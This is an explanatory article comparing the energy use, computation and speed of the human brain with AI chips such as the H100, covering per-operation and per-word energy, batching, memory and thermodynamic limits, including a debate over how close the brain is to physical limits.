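# How brains and machines compare in energy, computation and speed, and what this means for robots and AI

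## What is being compared

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb draws. NVIDIA's H100, one of the chips behind leading AI systems, draws up to 700 watts, and AI companies install such chips by the thousand. The H100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Writers on energy and computing often compare these numbers. Riaz (2026) starts from this contrast in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power as a human brain?*. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts the gap between a brain and the largest supercomputer at more than a millionfold.

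The figures are sound enough, but a ratio of two power ratings doesn't account for how much work each machine does. A lorry burns more fuel per hour than a moped, but it may use less to move a tonne of parcels. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) raises this objection to the 20-watt comparison in *More than MACs*, arguing that one H100 can work on requests from many people at once, so a fair comparison has to divide the energy by the work done.

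The brain's power use of 20 watts can be calculated from how much glucose it burns. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a median consumption of 77 milligrams a minute for the brains of young adults. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so 77 milligrams a minute releases about 1.2 kilojoules a minute, or 20 watts. Based on the figures in *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), the brain has 2% of the body's weight and uses a fifth of its energy. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses a lower figure of 12 watts for the brain.

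It is harder to say how much of the brain's 20 watts to attribute to a particular task. Whatever a person is doing, the brain uses energy to keep its cells alive and ready to fire, regulate the body, and process sight and sound. Effortful mental tasks raise its consumption by only about 5% over rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025), so a person solving a crossword uses perhaps one extra watt. Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts, reasoning that the brain cannot switch the rest off. That seems reasonable for comparing whole systems, but counting only the extra watt would make the figure about 20 times smaller.

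The chip's power figure also depends on what is counted. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 700 watts for the chip alone and 1,370 watts "all-in", nearly double.

### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for receiving and sending signals. Pumps in its membrane hold the inside at a voltage about 60 to 70 millivolts below the outside. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage, and their effects add together. If the voltage crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires. It sends an electrical pulse lasting milliseconds, called a spike, down its output fibre, the axon. To a first approximation, a spike either happens or doesn't, and its size doesn't vary.

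The axon branches and ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells. A spike that arrives at a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals (neurotransmitters), which cross a narrow gap and change the voltage of the receiving neuron. About 80% of synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and the rest make it less likely. The strength of this effect, called the synaptic weight, differs from synapse to synapse and changes with experience. Neuroscientists attribute a large part of learning to these changes. A synapse therefore both stores information and takes part in the computation. Synapses are also unreliable by engineering standards. Lennie's calculation assumes that half of the spikes arriving at a synapse trigger no release.

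The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces this figure to a 2009 study of four male brains, with counts between 79 and 95 billion and a 95% confidence interval for the average of 73 to 99 billion. A later study applied the same technique to five elderly women and gave an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds no convincing explanation for the difference. This uncertainty matters little for comparisons with machines, because the number of synapses is much less certain. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in its report on the computing power needed to match the brain. Olin-Ammentorp's median of 6,000 synapses per neuron gives about 5 × 10¹⁴.

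The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire on average. In monkeys busy with a task, single neurons can briefly reach 100 spikes per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that as an average. Lennie calculated the average rate that the energy supply can support in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He converted the cortex's glucose supply into molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells use directly, then subtracted what the cells need for upkeep and for holding their resting voltage. This left 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for spikes. Reversing the effects of one spike takes about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, so the supply supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once, all in ways that reduced the energy needed per spike, he got 0.94.

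That result covers only the cortex, which holds about 16 billion of the brain's neurons according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. For the whole brain, Olin-Ammentorp uses 0.7 spikes per second per neuron, and Open Philanthropy uses 0.1 to 1. The round figure of one spike per second (1 hertz) is near the top of these estimates. At 0.7 spikes per second, a neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 spikes a second and sends one every 1.4 seconds.

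This description is simplified. The branches that receive a neuron's inputs also do some processing, and chemical signals can spread beyond a single synapse and the cell it connects to. Researchers don't yet know how much of this matters for what a brain can do. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet when Open Philanthropy's investigation appeared in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations.

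### How a chip runs a neural network

An artificial neuron sums its inputs, as a biological neuron does, but leaves out most of the biological detail. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. For example, with inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.4. This output roughly corresponds to a firing rate, and there are no separate spikes. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest language models have more than a trillion parameters.

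A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP. Engineers often compare a multiply-and-add to a synaptic operation, the effect of one spike crossing one synapse. Olin-Ammentorp uses this comparison but concedes that it is "undoubtedly reductive". *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* suggests that it may be a mistake to measure a nervous system in FLOP/s at all.

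Artificial neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier ones as its inputs. One run of an input through the whole network is called a forward pass. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. In ordinary use, each forward pass produces one new token, which the model adds to the text before running again to produce the next one. At about two FLOP per parameter, a model that uses 50 billion parameters once each per forward pass needs about 100 billion FLOP for every token it writes.

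The work needed for a FLOP depends on its precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Early large networks stored weights in 32 or 64 bits, and engineers have since got as low as 4. Fewer bits mean smaller circuits and less data to move. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones. The spread is wider with newer hardware. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips can do 160 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 × 10²¹ at 4 bits, which is 12.5 times as many. A FLOP/s figure without its precision is nearly useless for a comparison with a brain, especially since one estimate based on the size of synapses is that each stores about 4.7 bits.

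Moving data, rather than arithmetic, often limits the chip. Ordinary chips keep memory and processor separate, so the parameters have to be moved between them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, citing work by Dally and colleagues, gives about 20 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. Fetching also takes time. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, but the fast storage close to its arithmetic units holds well under a tenth of a gigabyte. A large model's parameters therefore have to be fetched from main memory on every forward pass. The speed of this depends on the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, which is 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100.

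At 8 bits per parameter, the 50-billion-parameter model takes up 50 gigabytes. By the chip's specifications, reading the model once takes 15 milliseconds, while the 100 billion FLOP for one token take 0.05 milliseconds at top speed. If the chip served a single user, its arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

The remedy is batching, in which the chip processes many requests together and fetches the parameters from memory once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as (*mb* + *k*)/*b*, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the fixed energy needed to fetch the parameters and *m* is the extra energy needed for each request. If *k* is 100 units and *m* is 1, a token takes 101 units when its request is processed alone and 2 units in a batch of 100. No batch can bring the energy per token below *m*, and larger batches also produce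 more intermediate results to store and move. Benchmark data that Olin-Ammentorp plots for 12 language models show that each user waits longer between tokens as the batch grows.

A brain processes one stream of experience as it arrives and stays efficient without batching, but it cannot answer 100 people at once.

### Rates, totals and ratings

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A brain uses 72 kilojoules in an hour, and an H100 chip at full power uses the same amount in 1 minute 43 seconds. Which one is more efficient depends on how much work each does with that energy.

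Latency is the time from an input to the response to it, and throughput is the amount of work finished per second. If a chip serves 300 people together and gives each of them a token every 30 milliseconds, its throughput is 10,000 tokens per second, but each person still waits 30 milliseconds for the next token. That delay is acceptable in a data centre, but a robot that is losing its balance needs a single response quickly, so latency matters more than throughput.

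Hardware's peak performance, which it could reach if nothing slowed it down, also differs from its sustained performance on real work. The H100 serving a single user has a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s but would sustain fewer than 7 trillion. Peak figures also depend on what they assume. The University of Tübingen's hardware documentation lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, twice SemiAnalysis' figure, because the higher rating assumes a network in which half of the weights are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Brains have a similar gap between burst and average activity. By Lennie's estimate, cortical neurons that averaged just 13 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

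### Five separate gaps

The question "Is the brain more efficient than a computer?" contains at least five questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

- How much computation does each perform? For the brain, Open Philanthropy finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible; a single H100 peaks at around 10¹⁵.
- How much energy does each spend, per operation or per finished piece of work? These two can come apart, since one machine may need many more operations than another for the same result.
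- How near is each to the physical limits? The best-known one is the Landauer limit, the least energy that must be dissipated to erase one bit at a given temperature. Using little energy is not the same as being near a limit: Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, put a neuron's cost of computing at 10⁸ times the physical ideal.
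- What does it cost to learn? A language model acquires its parameters in a separate and expensive training phase before anyone uses it, whereas a brain learns while it works.
- How fast is each? Neurons manage at most about a thousand spikes per second and chips run at billions of cycles per second, but that compares the parts. The time to finish a task is a different measurement.

Machines have long led the brain on some of these measures and trailed it on others. *Computers versus Brains* (Fischetti, 2011) put Fujitsu's K, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, at four times the brain's computing speed and ten times its storage. K also used as much electricity as 10,000 homes, far more than a brain uses. The computing lead is less certain than the power gap because it depends on how the brain's computation is estimated. K ran at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is a thousand times the low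 end of Open Philanthropy's range for the brain and a tenth of the high end.

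## Energy per operation and per piece of work

The brain's energy per operation is its energy use divided by the number of operations it performs. Physiologists know the energy use better, but only as a total, and much of that 20 watts goes to things a chip designer wouldn't call computing.

### What the brain spends its energy on

Magnetic resonance studies of rats and people suggest that signalling uses 70–75% of the waking cortex's energy and upkeep uses the rest. Spikes may account for only a small part of this energy. In the calculation that gave an average of 0.16 spikes per second, spikes used 13% of the cortex's energy, while holding cells at their resting voltage used more than three times as much.

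Levy and Calvert divided the energy differently, into computation (roughly, a neuron combining its inputs) and communication (mainly, sending spikes to other neurons). The preprint *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. These figures don't add up to 20 watts because they cover only two uses of energy in one part of the brain. They also count energy in ATP rather than glucose, and cells lose some energy when they use glucose to make ATP.

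The exact ratio is less certain than the finding that communication uses far more energy than computation. A year earlier, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, had estimated that computation uses 0.2 watts and communication a little over 20 times as much. The ratio also depends on which of a neuron's activities count as computation, and neuroscientists have no agreed definition.

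Dividing by 0.1 watts instead of 20 would raise the brain's apparent efficiency 200-fold. That would be unfair to chips, which also spend far more energy on moving data than on arithmetic. An H100's 700 watts covers both, so it is fairer to use total power for both the brain and the chip.

### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's operations at its synapses. With 10¹⁴ synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes per second, the brain performs 7 × 10¹³ synaptic operations a second. Dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 trillion operations per joule, and 10¹⁵ synapses would give 35 trillion. Each operation uses between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), including its share of the whole brain's upkeep. If half of the arriving spikes trigger no neurotransmitter release and only the others are counted, the number of operations per joule halves.

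At its peak, an H100 does 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers and 2.8 trillion with 8-bit ones, counting only the chip's own 700 watts. Each multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, so this is 0.7 or 1.4 trillion multiply-and-adds per joule. The brain therefore does 5 to 50 times as many operations per joule as the chip at 16 bits, and 2.5 to 25 times as many at 8 bits.

Most of the 170 accelerators that Olin-Ammentorp surveyed also fall below 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approach or exceed that figure. Chip makers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so this comparison probably overstates the chips' efficiency by a factor of two. On current trends, Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to shrink and perhaps close within a decade.

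On paper, some of the newest hardware may already have closed the gap with the brain. NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt site of Rubin chips work out at 20 trillion FLOP per joule at 4 bits, or 10 trillion multiply-and-adds, which is within the brain's range. At 16 bits, the figure is only 1.6 trillion FLOP per joule. Four bits is arguably the better comparison, because a synapse stores about 4.7 bits.

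However, the chips' figures are peaks, whereas the brain's is an average over real activity. *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, assumes that H100s serving a chatbot reach about 10% of their peak computing speed while drawing about 70% of their maximum power. That maximum is 1,500 watts per chip, including servers and cooling. On these assumptions, the chips perform about 0.09 trillion FLOP per joule, a fifteenth of what their specifications suggest.

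Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, assumes a sustained figure ten times higher, 1 trillion FLOP per joule, for the hardware of 2026. This is a round number chosen to be below the makers' peak ratings, not a measurement. Measurements suggest that lower precision saves less energy in practice than peak ratings imply. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, metered the chips' energy while 86 freely downloadable language models answered test questions. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights doubles an H100's peak rating, but it cut energy use by only 21% on a server with eight H100s.

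The brain's own operation count is also uncertain. Sharma finds estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in the literature. The low end counts only spikes crossing synapses, and the estimate rises if processing in a neuron's branches and slower chemical signals are included. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain performs 50 trillion FLOP per joule. The table compares this with the synapse count, taking each synaptic operation as two FLOP. It also includes Sharma's sustained figure for El Capitan, a supercomputer for scientific work.

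| Hardware | Trillion FLOP per joule | Brain's lead, counting synaptic operations | Brain's lead at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit peak | 1.4 | 5 to 50 times | 35 times |
| H100, 8-bit peak | 2.8 | 2.5 to 25 times | 18 times |
| H100 serving a chatbot, on Epoch AI's assumptions | 0.09 | 75 to 750 times | 530 times |
| Rubin site, 4-bit peak | 20 | 0.35 to 3.5 times | 2.5 times |
| El Capitan, 64-bit sustained | 0.06 | 120 to 1,200 times | 850 times |

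Open Philanthropy's full range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is too wide to establish whether the brain or an H100 chip performs more operations per joule. At the low end, the brain performs 0.5 trillion FLOP per joule, and the H100's 16-bit peak is nearly three times as high. At the high end, the brain performs about 3,500 times as many FLOP per joule as the chip does at that peak. The brain probably uses less energy per operation in real use, but how much less depends on what counts as an operation in the brain.

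### Energy per word

Energy per word avoids this problem because it measures finished work without counting operations. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word. At 100 words a minute it uses 12 joules per word, and at 300 it uses 4. Olin-Ammentorp points out that other activities, such as playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube, produce information at a similar rate, about ten bits a second.

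Olin-Ammentorp used published measurements of 12 language models running on H100s and newer NVIDIA chips, and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT suggests that one H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1,050 joules per second and produces 500 tokens, or about 400 words, in that time. This works out to 2.6 joules per word. The chip needs about 50 times as much power as a brain but produces words about 120 times as fast, spread over many users, so it uses less energy per word.

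The machines' lead can disappear with a different model. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, used roughly 3 joules per token in Yang and Armour's measurements. At two tokens per word, that is 6 joules per word, the same as a brain. Epoch AI's conversion of 0.75 words per token would make it 4.

Those measurements also cover only the accelerators. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which follows the method of the benchmark that Olin-Ammentorp used, divides the energy a chip uses while its batch is full by the tokens it produces in that time. This leaves out idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling. The paper puts accelerators at 50–70% of a data centre's power, so the full energy use would be 1.4 to 2 times as high. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, included these other uses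 for Google's own machines and found a total of about 1.7 times the accelerators' energy. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks that the chips take less than half of an AI data centre's power, which would put the multiple above 2. A correction of this size would make Qwen3-235B less efficient than the brain, but a model that uses 2 joules per word on the chip alone would still be more efficient.

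A different correction favours the brain, which also sees, hears and keeps a body upright while it talks. The 5% figure for effortful tasks relies on scans of glucose consumption and blood flow because measuring ATP in a living human brain is very invasive, as Quanta Magazine explains. If talking used only that extra watt, the brain would use 0.3 joules per word, less than nearly any language model.

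Olin-Ammentorp's reason for counting all 20 watts also applies to the rest of the body. A brain can't run without a body, just as a chip can't run without its cooling. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, or 30 joules per word.

The comparison also assumes people write as fast as they talk. Someone who takes 20 minutes to write a 400-word page uses 24 kilojoules in the brain alone, or 60 joules per word. Epoch AI's H100 uses about 1 kilojoule for a page of that length. The machine's advantage in composing routine prose is therefore probably greater than the one calculated from talking speed.

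### What happens without batching

The low energy per word depends on batching. In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculates the energy needed to fetch the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter. Each forward pass reads 35 gigabytes, which takes about 1.1 joules with the type of memory that data-centre chips used in 2017. If 32 users share the pass, that comes to 0.03 joules each, compared with the full 1.1 joules for a single user.

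*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the same effect on one H100, where increasing the batch size from 1 request to 64 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. In the formula (*mb* + *k*)/*b* from the previous section, a 45-fold drop means that the fixed energy *k* is about 150 times the energy *m* added by each request. Even in a batch of 64, the fixed energy would account for about 70% of the energy per token.

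Yang and Armour found a smaller difference on their server with eight H100s, where serving one request at a time used an average of 6.6 times as much energy per token as serving full batches (range 2.9 to 18.5). With single requests, the server produced one-eleventh as many tokens per second, but its power draw fell by only a third because chips still use a lot of power while waiting for data.

The penalty is probably smaller because most of the models tested were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Different requests use different parameters, so a bigger batch requires fetching more of them, and the requests share less of that work.

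When each machine handled one request at a time, as it would if it served only one person, the models used between 9.8 and 33 joules per token. That is 13 to 66 joules per word, depending on the model and on how many tokens make a word. The brain uses between a half and an eleventh as much.

A desktop computer is no more energy-efficient. From Apple's published figures, Adolf calculates that a Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip uses up to 15 joules per token when running a model with 27 billion parameters. This upper limit assumes peak power throughout, and storing the parameters in fewer bits would reduce it by a factor of perhaps three to four. A robot's on-board computer, like a desktop, serves a single user.

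Large batches are also hard to maintain when the text gets long. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and each request needs its own store. As the stores grow, fewer requests fit in the chip's memory. When Yang and Armour let models write very long answers, the number of requests running at once fell to 19–37% of what it had been, while the chips' power hardly dropped. The last tokens of an answer took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first.

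### Memory

The brain can do without batching because each synapse applies its own stored weight on the spot.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses could store 59 to 590 terabytes, at about 4.7 bits each, enough to distinguish 26 strengths. The most memory on any of the 170 accelerators in the survey is 288 gigabytes, so the brain's capacity is about 200 to 2,000 times as large. Holding the same amount in the main memory of H100s would take 740 to 7,400 of them, and even 740 would draw about half a megawatt at full power.

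This is a capacity, and nobody knows how much of it the brain uses to store useful information. Synapses can differ in size for reasons unrelated to memory. The estimate also leaves out whatever the brain holds in short-lived electrical and chemical states. A language model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up one terabyte, a sixtieth of the low estimate for the brain.

Chip designers can't easily put all the memory beside the arithmetic circuits. The fastest memory needs six transistors per bit and takes up a lot of space, and recent manufacturing advances have hardly shrunk it. Some companies build chips that keep a network's parameters next to the circuits that use them, but even Cerebras' CS-3, a processor the size of a silicon wafer, may need external memory for large models.

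A model becomes much less efficient when it is too large for its chip's memory. Yang and Armour ran two such models on one accelerator and kept the overflow in the memory of the ordinary processor beside it. The models produced tokens at 4–22% of the speed the researchers would expect if everything had fitted, and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token.

### Energy per prompt and per task

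People who use a chatbot usually care about the energy for a whole answer, which is commonly measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, the energy a brain uses in three minutes.

A widely quoted 2023 estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query was based on 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, far more than most exchanges contain. A measurement of an earlier model, BLOOM, gave 4 Wh per query, but it didn't use batching. Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, with 500 tokens of output and a newer chip, and got 0.3 Wh.

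Companies have since published their own figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, but he didn't explain what this covered. Elsworth and colleagues' figure is more useful because they explained what it included. They measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025, counting idle machines and cooling but not training. A narrower method like those of earlier studies would have given 0.10 Wh. The team also reports that the energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

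An estimate of energy per prompt can depend more on the method used than on the model. Elsworth and colleagues show that two published methods give about 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt for the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a sixfold difference.

The newest estimate, by Ostrovsky for Epoch AI in July 2026, is higher, at about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. It includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model, so it doesn't show that answering a prompt now takes more energy.

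These figures are all for short exchanges. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would use about 2.5 Wh on a prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, and almost 40 Wh on one with 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages. A person listening to those 200 pages at 200 words a minute would need more than six hours, and their brain would use about 125 Wh in that time.

Many recent models can write out long reasoning before they answer, which uses more energy, though users often see only the answer. In 44 comparisons of the same model with and without this reasoning, Yang and Armour found that it multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. The median gain was 4.5 points on a suite of seven tests, and scores fell in eight of the comparisons, partly because some models ran out of their token allowance before finishing. Energy per visible word therefore understates the energy needed for a difficult answer. The figure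 of 6 joules per word for people also leaves out the thinking they do before they speak.

For hard problems, energy per correct answer is a better measure. Yang and Armour tested models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that gives contestants three hours for 15 problems. Among models that got at least 80% right, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh of accelerator energy. A contestant's brain uses 60 Wh in three hours, which is 4 Wh per correct answer for someone who solves all 15 problems and 12 Wh for someone who solves five. The most efficient of these models use less energy than either contestant, and the least efficient use several times more.

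Models that used more energy often scored no higher. On one type of chip, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B with reasoning off, and scored slightly lower.

The table converts these figures into the time a 20-watt brain would take to use the same energy.

| Piece of work | Energy | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, as measured by Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
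| Free chatbot prompt with a share of development, from Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| GPT-4o with 10,000 tokens of input, from Epoch AI | 2.5 Wh | 7.5 minutes |
| Correct AIME answer from a model scoring at least 80%, from Yang and Armour | 1.5 to 50 Wh | 4.5 minutes to 2.5 hours |
| GPT-4o with 100,000 tokens of input, from Epoch AI | 40 Wh | 2 hours |

AI agents, such as coding assistants that work through long tasks by themselves, probably use much more energy than chatbots. Ostrovsky says so but gives no figure. The closest measurement comes from Yang and Armour's tests, in which a set of programming problems took a median of 5.9 Wh per correct answer, as much energy as a brain uses in 18 minutes. Those problems are much shorter than the jobs people now give to agents.

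At the 2.1 joules per token that Epoch AI's estimate implies, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens during a job would use about 117 Wh, as much as a brain uses in just under six hours. The figure could be several times higher, since late tokens take more energy than early ones and the agent also has to read files and the results of its own commands. It could also be lower with a smaller model. At 117 Wh, the agent would use somewhat less energy than a programmer's brain if the job would take the programmer a full day, but about six times as much if it would take an hour.

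## How far brains and chips are from the physical limits

Energy per operation shows whether a brain or a chip is more efficient today. How much either can improve depends on the least energy that physics allows for a computation, and on how close a working machine can get to that minimum.

### The Landauer limit

The best-known energy minimum applies to erasing information. Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed it in 1961, according to Physics World. Erasure resets a bit that could be 0 or 1 to 0. This lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses.

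Adding entropy to the surroundings takes energy, and the hotter they are, the more it takes. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). At temperature *T*, adding one bit of entropy (*k* ln 2) takes *kT* ln 2 of energy, which leaves the machine as heat. At body temperature (310 kelvin), that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

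This is so little heat that physicists did not measure it until half a century later. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the experiment, which tracked a tiny bead as it moved between two wells created by a laser.

At the Landauer limit, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. Riedel is convinced that the brain can't exceed this rate, which Open Philanthropy rounds to 10²². He expects the brain's actual rate to be much lower, because most processes in the brain, such as cell maintenance, produce entropy without computing anything.

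The synapse count in the previous section implies that the brain uses 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per synaptic operation, enough energy to erase 10 million to 100 million bits at the Landauer limit. An H100 at its 16-bit peak uses 0.7 picojoules per FLOP, enough to erase about 240 million bits. These figures don't yet show how much energy either machine wastes, because a useful operation may have to erase many bits, and a real machine also needs energy for things other than erasure.

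### What the limit leaves out

Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit very slowly, and a machine that has to finish quickly loses more energy. Physicists and engineers disagree about whether reliability also requires extra energy. Wiring has no Landauer limit, because moving a bit doesn't erase it.

A colder machine has a lower limit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit is a quarter of its value at body temperature. However, a refrigerator then has to pump the heat into a warmer room, and even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving.

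A computation that erases nothing has no Landauer minimum. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information unless the machine keeps the inputs. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses nothing. A reversible computer uses only steps that it can undo. It keeps its intermediate results until it has copied out the answer, then runs backwards to return the memory that held them to its starting state without erasing anything.

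*Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces this idea to work Charles Bennett began in 1973, followed by decades of research on how much extra time and memory it takes. Riedel puts the slowdown for large computations at two to three times at worst. The machine must still erase bits to take in new inputs and write final outputs, but there are usually far fewer of these than bits in the intermediate results. Today's computers wouldn't benefit, because they lose thousands of times *kT* per operation for other reasons. Reversible logic only helps in hardware that also recovers the energy it puts into each switch.

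### Whether the brain is near a practical limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell disagreed, concluding in *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. He thought this mattered because a small gap would leave AI less room for sudden progress.

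In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's analysis. He was impressed by it but couldn't judge whether it was correct, and he was puzzled that so few people had discussed it. Cannell's case has three premises: reliable switching takes more than the Landauer minimum, a synapse does more than flip a bit, and wires use most of the energy.

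**Reliable switching.** Heat jostles the parts of a switch, so the switch needs an energy barrier to hold its state. By Cannell's figures, a switch with a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts (eV), about the Landauer limit, is wrong 49% of the time, and one with a barrier of 0.1 eV is wrong 1% of the time. He takes 1 eV (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), about 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy of a reliable bit.

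DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a machine needs this energy to hold a bit but could recover most of it afterwards, losing only *kT* ln 2. Cannell answered that brains and ordinary chips don't recover the energy, and that he had meant only machines of that kind.

DaemonicSigil then accepted about 1 eV for hardware that discards the energy of each bit, and Cannell accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation". They still disagree about whether any machine could erase a bit reliably at close to *kT* ln 2. DaemonicSigil argued that one could, using a longer calculation in *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit*. Cannell objected that the calculation averages over many bits, whereas a logic circuit has to erase one particular bit at a particular moment. This dispute accounts for at most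 a factor of 50 out of Yudkowsky's factor of half a million.

Cannell's estimate depends heavily on the premise that a synaptic operation is comparable to an analogue multiplication, in which the number of charged particles that cross a membrane represents a value. Random variation in that number limits the precision, and he reasons that *b* bits of precision need about 2²ᵇ particles. Eight bits therefore need about 65,000 particles, or roughly 6,000 eV at 0.1 eV each.

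In the comments on Gietelink Oldenziel's prize announcement, Yudkowsky objected that a spike uses about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules to cross a synapse, and that thousands of ions then flow through the cell's membrane. The cell has to pump all of them back, and he saw no reason why a computation should need so many. Cannell replied that a cell needs that many to do a multiplication with particles, but agreed that the brain would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if a synapse performed only a one-bit operation.

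DaemonicSigil pointed out that multiplication doesn't physically have to be done this way. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 eV at the Landauer limit. The table shows how much the brain's apparent waste depends on the method of multiplication chosen for comparison. It leaves out wiring and uses 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per synaptic operation.

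| What a synaptic operation is assumed to need | Minimum energy | Brain's energy use, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.02 eV | 10 million to 100 million |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication, from DaemonicSigil | 0.32 eV | 600,000 to 6 million |
| Analogue multiplication at 4.7 bits, by Cannell's method | 70 eV | 2,600 to 26,000 |
| Analogue multiplication at 8 bits, from Cannell | 6,000 eV | 30 to 300 |

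Cannell's choice of 8 bits is a weak point in his argument. He bases it partly on the 5 to 8 bits of precision that he says artificial networks need for learning, but the synapse measurements he cites average only about 5 bits. At 4.7 bits, the figure based on synapse size, his method gives a minimum about 100 times lower. Cannell says the more precise synapses would dominate the total, which is true if there are enough of them.

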